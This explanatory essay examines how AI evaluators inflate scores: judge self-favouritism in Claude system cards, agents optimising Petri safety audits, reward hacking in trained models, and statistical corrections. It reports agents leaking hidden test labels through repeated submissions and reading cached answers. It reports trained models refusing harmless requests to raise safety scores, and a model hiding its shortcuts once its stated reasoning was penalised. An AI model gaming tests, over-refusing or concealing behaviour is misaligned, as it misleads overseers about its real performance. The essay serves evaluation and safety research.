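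In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, especially when reminded that they were Claude. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed less than 0.2 points of favouritism. Sonnet 4.6, the judge in the study by Chen and colleagues, fell in between, with noticeable favouritism in three of the test's four variants. In the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the bias reached 0.4 points for Opus 4.7 and was undetectable for Opus 4.8.

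These results are reassuring only about bias towards a name, because a small Claude model wrote all the transcripts and only the label changed. In the experiments on chat models, judges preferred their students' answers even though they couldn't identify them, and a test that changes only the label would miss that preference. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem elsewhere in the Opus 4.8 card, where Opus 4.7 graded how well models follow Anthropic's written principles. Anthropic warns there that a model may get good marks only because it reasons in the same way as its grader.

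Comparing one Claude evaluator with another can't reveal a bias that the whole family shares, because the bias would appear under both. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the audit both with Opus 4.6 and with Mythos Preview itself as investigator and judge. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of that evaluation, reports no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself. For Opus 4.8, switching between two Claude investigators never reversed a significant difference between models.

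Judges from other companies provide a better check, and Anthropic reports Petri results that include them. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that now maintains Petri, audited Opus 4.8 with the UK AI Security Institute, using Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. Opus 4.8 scored as the best-aligned public model on nearly all of the six metrics. The card gives only the average of the three judges, which cuts any one judge's favouritism to a third but doesn't remove or reveal it. The separate scores would show whether GPT-5.5 and Gemini also put Opus 4.8 first. If they did, a preference by Claude for its own family could not explain the result.

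### When Petri became the target

In a later part of the study, Chen and colleagues used Petri scores as the objective. Twelve Opus 4.8 agents spent a week on each of two larger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, trying to improve ten safety dimensions at once. Because the untrained models were already nearly safe on most dimensions, a plain geometric mean would often have been zero. The score was instead

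(dimensions improved / 10) × geometric mean of the shares closed on those dimensions.

Closing 20% of the headroom on all ten dimensions gives a score of 20%, and so does closing 40% on five of them.

The best accepted versions scored 21.6% for GLM and 38.7% for Qwen. The average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for GLM and from 6.54 to 4.30 for Qwen. Models could score much higher by refusing more. One version of GLM reached 48.0% but was rejected because it failed a check for refusals of harmless requests. That check was involved in 69 of the 73 rejections for GLM and 84 of the 90 for Qwen.

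The winners barely passed this check. It rejected a version only if the whole confidence interval for its refusal score lay above a threshold set by the untrained model. GLM's winner scored 1.047 against a threshold of 1.024, and Qwen's scored 1.015 against 1.005. Both passed because their intervals just reached the threshold, and Chen and colleagues concede that Qwen's verdict carries real measurement noise. The search had evidently increased refusal as far as it could without failing the check. When a check filters methods, they are optimised against it too, so its errors can also inflate the final score.

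Chen and colleagues then turned to a much stronger model, an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally applies. To save resources, the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, could only create training data, not change the training method. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. Training on the best one, which had around 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public data, closed 65% of the headroom on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after full production training, closed 72%.

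Both percentages come from the same audit, but Sonnet 5 used the audit score to pick its winner. Anthropic says in the Sonnet 4.6 card that audit results inform broad training decisions for its own recent models, but that it doesn't train on the audit's scenarios or build training environments aimed at its metrics. If that also holds for Opus 4.8, the 65% includes a home-field advantage that Opus 4.8's 72% mostly lacks, and the true difference is probably larger than 7 points. Favouritism towards Claude would not distort the comparison much, since both models are Claude. Errors specific to the judge are a greater concern, because only Sonnet 5's search could select for them.

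Petri audits also can't show whether a model behaves well in general or only when it suspects a test. The search rejected methods that made the model more likely to remark on being tested, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to rate how artificial conversations looked, the model easily distinguished fully simulated audits from real use. Anthropic is somewhat reassured by experiments in which suppressing the model's internal signs of this awareness changed its behaviour only modestly. Training can also hide a behaviour without removing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them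 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Chen and colleagues limit their claim to the ten failures they optimised and measured, and say that it doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. They also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a production model would normally undergo. The agent was not optimising the main study's public benchmarks this time, so they could have served as an outside check on the Opus checkpoint, but Chen and colleagues report only the Petri result. Some of those benchmarks may be too easy for a model this strong. A new audit with judges from other companies would avoid that problem and show how much of the 65% depends on the original judge.

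## Comparing the cases: which checks exposed the advantage and what they cost

Each of the nine cases compares a system's result on the evaluator that shaped it with its result on an outside check. The table shows one comparison from each case. The search and chat rows give final results, and the other rows give gains.

| Case | How the evaluator reached the system | Training evaluator | Outside check | What the check was |
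|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation contest (Command A) | Preference tuning and reranking | Better in 7 of 7 language pairs | Better in 5 of 7 | Professional annotators |
| Controlled translation (English to Chinese) | COMET chose among 20 candidates | +1.16 COMET points | −0.34 BLEURT points | Another trained metric |
| Search (twelve simulated runs) | UMBRELA reordered the results | NDCG above 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.72 | Human assessors |
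| Chat (Gemini's student against GPT-4o's) | Gemini wrote the training answers | 59.8% of wins | 47.0% of wins | Three human annotators |
| Training against a 3B judge (0.5B policy) | Reinforcement learning | +34 points accepted | −8 points correct | Answer key |
| Self-judged mathematics | The model's verdicts chose its training pairs | +22 points accepted | −1 point correct | Answer key |
| Human approval (programming) | Reward modelled on raters' tests | +14.3 points approved | Almost no change | Full test suite |
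| Weak-to-strong research (top method) | Agents chose methods by score | PGR of 0.97 on chat | 0.94 on mathematics, 0.47 on coding | New datasets |
| Safety research (deception) | Agents chose methods by score | 82% of headroom closed | 28% closed | Petri audit |

Averaging these differences would be meaningless because the rows use different units. Wahi points out that the gap between two scores depends on the scale. Dividing every COMET score by 100 would shrink COMET's advantage a hundredfold without changing the translations.

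The share of each gain that the check confirmed has no units, but it is no easier to average. In the same safety study, it is 34% for deception and 109% for prompt injection, where the winning method did better in the audit than on the benchmarks. It is negative for the COMET row. The checks also differ in independence. BLEURT makes some of the same errors as COMET, so it probably understates the advantage, whereas checking against an answer key avoids this problem because it involves no judgment of quality. Researchers also mostly studied situations where they expected trouble, so even a sound average would not describe AI systems in general.

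### What goes with a large gap

More optimisation usually widens the gap until it nears a ceiling. In the programming experiment on self-judging, the gap nearly tripled as the number of candidates rose from one to 16. But when *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) extended the self-judging loop to five rounds, the pass rate rose to about 0.9 and stayed there.

The training algorithm matters as well as the amount of training. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images as well as text, to answer harmless questions about a picture and refuse risky ones. As a stress test, they rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalised everything else. With the RLOO algorithm, 67% to 68% of outputs exploited the reward, compared with 48% to 53% with GRPO. DAPO was as bad as RLOO with a 2B model but slightly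 better than GRPO with an 8B model.

The ceiling depends on the room for error, since a judge can only wrongly accept answers that are wrong. A hard benchmark isn't risky in itself. On the hardest levels of the MATH problems, Qwen3-4B was right 64% of the time when it could reason normally, and the gap before training was only 0.086. Zhou suggests estimating the risk before training as

risk = (judge's false-positive rate) × (1 − accuracy).

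For Qwen3-4B on school mathematics, this estimate is 0.65 × 0.79 = 0.51. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and its score inflated less. The estimate is only a guide, because Qwen3-8B started as a stricter judge of itself than the 4B and 14B versions, at 44%, but ended as the most lenient of the three, at 93%.

The remaining feature is the quality of the evaluator. Wang's judges were harder to exploit if they were better beforehand at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yao and colleagues varied both the reward and the model size. With a reward that checked only the form of the output and favoured refusals, 42.6% of the 2B model's outputs were exploits. Checking for keywords from a reference answer cut this to 25.5%. Keeping the poor reward but using a 32B model cut it to 18.3%, and making both changes cut it to 11.9%.

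More checking did not always help. With an added keyword test for visual evidence, the 2B model's rate rose slightly, to 27.7%. All these rates come from Qwen3-VL-235B, a larger relative of the trained models, so they may not reflect errors the whole family shares.

### How much inflation each check exposes

Zhou's data allow a direct comparison of checks, because several judges scored the same model's answers before and after training. The next table gives the change in pass rate under each check for one run, calculated from Zhou's acceptance rates. In that run, the training judge's pass rate rose by about 20 points while accuracy stayed flat. The last column gives the share of this false gain that each check would expose, rounded to the nearest 5%.

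| Check | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Gain it reports | Inflation exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same judge, new questions | 65%, 91% | 20 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, same family | 59%, 83% | 19 points | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B, same family | 57%, 77% | 15 points | 25% |
| Gemma-3-12B, another family | 76%, 92% | 12 points | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, another family | 48%, 57% | 5 points | 75% |
| Unanimous panel of three families | 44%, 55% | 7 points | 65% |
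| Answer key | 0%, 0% | −1 point | 100% |

Testing on new questions doesn't correct the judge's own errors, and selection luck remains even when a whole search is repeated. Anthropic reports that the agents' best deception methods closed an average of 85% of the headroom over several runs, near the main run's 82%. This shows that the search is repeatable, but each run's figure is its maximum, so each has the same upward bias.

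Judges from other model families exposed more of the advantage than related judges did, though the two outside judges differed widely. Llama did well partly because it was strict with all answers. After the system was trained, Llama accepted only 65% of the correct answers, down from 75%. Qwen3-14B was better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, accepting correct answers 17 points more often, compared with 8 points for Llama. A developer should therefore test a candidate judge on the trained system's own answers instead of relying on the judge's family. The grading procedure can matter even more. When Llama had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 3.5% of the wrong answers.

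The panel did no better than its strictest member. Its main benefit is protection against relying on a single lenient judge such as Gemma.

Zhou's comparison did not include people, so their ranking has to come from other cases. Professional annotators exposed the inflated translation scores that several related metrics had missed. But the programming raters, who had ten minutes and could run code, still approved nearly half of the wrong programs. Careful human review ranks above a panel of models when the reviewers have information that the training evaluator lacked, such as the source text, though quick approval may rank below the panel.

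Grading against ground truth eliminates judge error, but only for what the answer key covers. It doesn't prevent a method from overfitting to the setup. In the weak-to-strong study, the server had the correct labels from the start, but a promising method still produced no clear gain in production.

Weaker checks can be enough when the judge's task is hard to get wrong. *H²R* (2026) trains models on mathematics with a reward based on hints, and OpenAI's o3-mini both wrote the hints and judged the answers. Two other judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rescored the results. GPT-4o marked 8 of 46 answers correct without the hints and 14 with them, while DeepSeek-R1 marked 7 and 13 correct. All the judges had a complete human solution to compare with, which made them less likely to accept a plausible but wrong answer. Two of the researchers also marked 25 answers without knowing which version had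 produced them. The agreement makes favouritism by o3-mini an unlikely explanation for the gain, although with only 46 problems, six more correct answers could still be luck.

### Testing the judge

Tuning a judge can inflate its measured agreement with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality on a five-point scale. The judge matched the reference score 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune its prompt, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 with the same prompt.

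The judge matched 12 of the original 15 items (80%) and 28 of the full set of 54 (52%). The full set includes the original 15, so the drop on fresh items was even larger, to 16 of 39 (41%). Some of the drop may come from the labels, because senior engineers scored the first 15 directories and a model tuned to agree with them labelled the rest. The first sample was also so small that, even without any tuning, 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

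This judge was hard to improve by instruction. Wahi spent four rounds rewriting the rubric, and agreement on the 54 directories stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. Agreement rose to 51.9% when the judge had to write its explanation before its score, with the rubric unchanged. That is five more directories than in the previous round, but it is also the best of six rounds on the same items, so part of the gain may again be luck.

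Small held-out sets have the same weakness. In Wahi's largest test of prompt tuning, scores rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain amounts to only two cases, though Wahi considers the match unlikely to be coincidence.

Average agreement can also be the wrong thing to test. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Across all answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But choosing the top-scored answer to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choices that perfect choices would have achieved.

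Most of the agreement between the judge's scores and the reference scores came from differences between prompts, since some prompts lead to poor answers from every model. These differences made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. They raise the overall correlation but don't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied.

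Asking the judge to compare two answers directly recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, its choices captured 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%. However, 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates both figures, and the benefit was less consistent when the judge chose among four answers. A judge that will choose outputs or checkpoints therefore needs to be tested on that kind of choice. For ranking whole systems, average agreement may be enough if the systems have not used the judge.

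### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Corrections that rely only on other automatic metrics, such as MINTADJUST, leave any errors that the metrics share. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method introduced in 2023, instead combines many judge verdicts with a small random sample of human ones:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers − (judge's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample).

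The part in brackets estimates how much the judge overrates this particular system.

In an invented example, a judge passes 90% of a system's 5,000 answers. The judge and human graders then each grade another 200 answers drawn at random from the same system. The judge passes 180 (90%), and the people pass 130 (65%), all of which the judge also passed. Subtracting this 25-point gap from the judge's 90% on the 5,000 answers gives a corrected rate of 65%.

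The uncertainty comes mostly from the sample. The judge and the people disagree on 50 of the 200 answers, always in the same direction, so the disagreement has a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The judge's verdicts on the 5,000 answers have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.1875/200 + 0.09/5,000) = 0.061,

or 6.1 points either way. The human labels alone also give 65%, with a margin of

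1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35/200) = 0.066,

or 6.6 points. The 5,000 judge verdicts were worth about 38 extra human labels.

A better judge would have saved far more human labels. If it wrongly passed only 5% of all answers and rejected no correct ones, the margin would be 3.3 points, which would take about 800 human labels to match. The method saves labels to the extent that the judge's verdicts vary with the human ones, and an exploited judge's verdicts hardly vary because it passes nearly everything.

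Such a judge can even make the estimate worse. After training, Zhou's self-judge accepted 91% of the wrong answers and about 97% of the correct ones. Checking 200 answers against the key would alone give a margin of error of 5.6 points, and adding 5,000 of the judge's verdicts by the formula above would widen it to 6.5. A refinement of the method avoids this by weighting the judge's contribution, with a weight that falls towards zero when the judge adds nothing. In the invented example, the best weight is about 0.7 and reduces the margin from 6.1 points to 5.9.

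Each system also needs its own correction. Suppose that before training, the same judge passed 75% of the system's answers and people passed 64%, so the correction was 11 points. Subtracting 11 points from the judge's 90% pass rate for the trained system would give 79%, when the true rate is about 65%. The 14-point error is the home-field advantage, which is the system's 15-point gain with the judge minus its 1-point gain with people.

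Measuring that advantage requires human labels for both versions. With 200 labels per version, the margin of error on the 14-point advantage is about 7.4 points, assuming that the judge's only errors before training were again passing work it should have failed. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,200 labels per version. The correction also treats human verdicts as correct, so it would not have helped where raters approved wrong programs.

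### Test sets with limited access

A sample of human labels or correct answers loses its value if developers keep consulting it. The reusable holdout, proposed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, limits how much each consultation reveals. Researchers get one labelled set to use freely, the working set, while a server keeps a second one hidden. For every method they submit, the server

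1. scores the method on both sets,
2. returns the working-set score if the two scores are close,
3. otherwise returns the hidden-set score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.

Suppose "close" means within 2 points. If a method scores 81.0 on the working set and 80.3 on the hidden set, the server returns 81.0, which reveals almost nothing new about the hidden items. If a method scores 88.0 and 81.0, it has overfitted the working set, so the server returns about 81.4 and deducts from the budget. Researchers can submit many methods as long as few of them overfit. The server also adds noise to the threshold so that nobody can determine it exactly. This check requires a second labelled set and makes scores less precise, and the hidden set must be large enough for real improvements to stand out from the noise.

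Exact scores can leak individual answers. In the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues found that agents submitted the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and the version that scored higher had the right label. They did this for the five items they were least sure of. If a test has 2,000 items and the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points, changing one answer shifts the PGR by 0.0025, which is visible in an exact score. With a reusable holdout, such a query would nearly always return the working-set score and reveal nothing about the hidden item. Practical limits on submissions did not stop such tricks, because the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully.

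Agents can also bypass the server. In early runs of Wahi's system, agents with access to files found cached results that contained the expected answers. They scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract reviews, compared with 68.1% for the same system in a sealed environment. A faulty test case exposed them because it required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, a finding no honest analysis would lead to. Wahi now plants such impossible cases and calls them canaries. Each canary takes up one test item, and an agent that recognised it could fail it on purpose.

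As with any held-out data, none of these measures corrects a faulty judge that labels both sets.

### A study with three separate evaluators

Suppose a team wants AI agents to find a training method that makes an open model less deceptive. The optimised benchmarks, hidden benchmark and Petri audits used by Chen and colleagues are a good starting point. The design below keeps that structure but makes the hidden benchmark and the audits more independent.

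| Role | Evaluator | When it gives scores | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three benchmarks with different formats | After every attempt | About $960 for the agents, plus 75 GPU-hours |
| Selecting | Two hidden benchmarks by other authors | Once for each of five finalists | Feedback that the agents can't use |
| Final | New audits with judges from two other companies, and people checking 200 transcripts per model | Once, for the winner and the untrained model | About $10,000 for the people |

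The training costs assume five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues report, and 150 half-hour attempts on one GPU. Deception that appears only over days of work would be much more expensive to study, because every attempt would need a long evaluation. The agents can see these scores as often as they like, since nobody will report them as the result.

The selecting evaluator takes little compute to run, but benchmarks held back for it can't guide the search. This matters because agents that optimised for a single benchmark found methods that failed on others. With five suitable benchmarks, using three for training and two for selection is a reasonable compromise. Two hidden benchmarks are safer than one, since the prompt-injection method that failed on two outside benchmarks did well on a third, which would have missed the failure if used alone.

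Before the final test, the team should record which method it will test and what result would count as success. Chen and colleagues already required something similar of each agent, which had to describe its method before training and could not change the description once it saw the score. The auditor and judges in the final test should come from different companies than the agents and the training judges, which Petri allows.

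Human review is the largest expense. If each transcript takes ten minutes, 400 transcripts take about 67 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, the review would cost about $10,000, roughly ten times the cost of running the agents. Measuring the advantage to within 3 points, as in the earlier example, would raise the review cost to about $60,000. These figures are consistent with Anthropic's expectation that evaluation will become the main bottleneck in this kind of research.

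A team with less money can limit its checks to transcripts that the training evaluator scored higher after training than before. Yao and colleagues use this idea to test whether training creates new failures. If exploits are more common among the newly rewarded outputs than among all outputs, the reward is favouring exploits. The result doesn't estimate how often the model deceives overall, because the sample isn't random.

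If the team changes its method after seeing the final result, the final evaluator has become another selecting evaluator, and the next version needs new audits and new human labels. A method with a known false gain, such as one that scores well only by refusing most requests, is also worth putting through the final test. If the final evaluator rates the resulting model as much improved, it shares the training evaluator's error. Having people also check 200 of that model's transcripts would add about $5,000.
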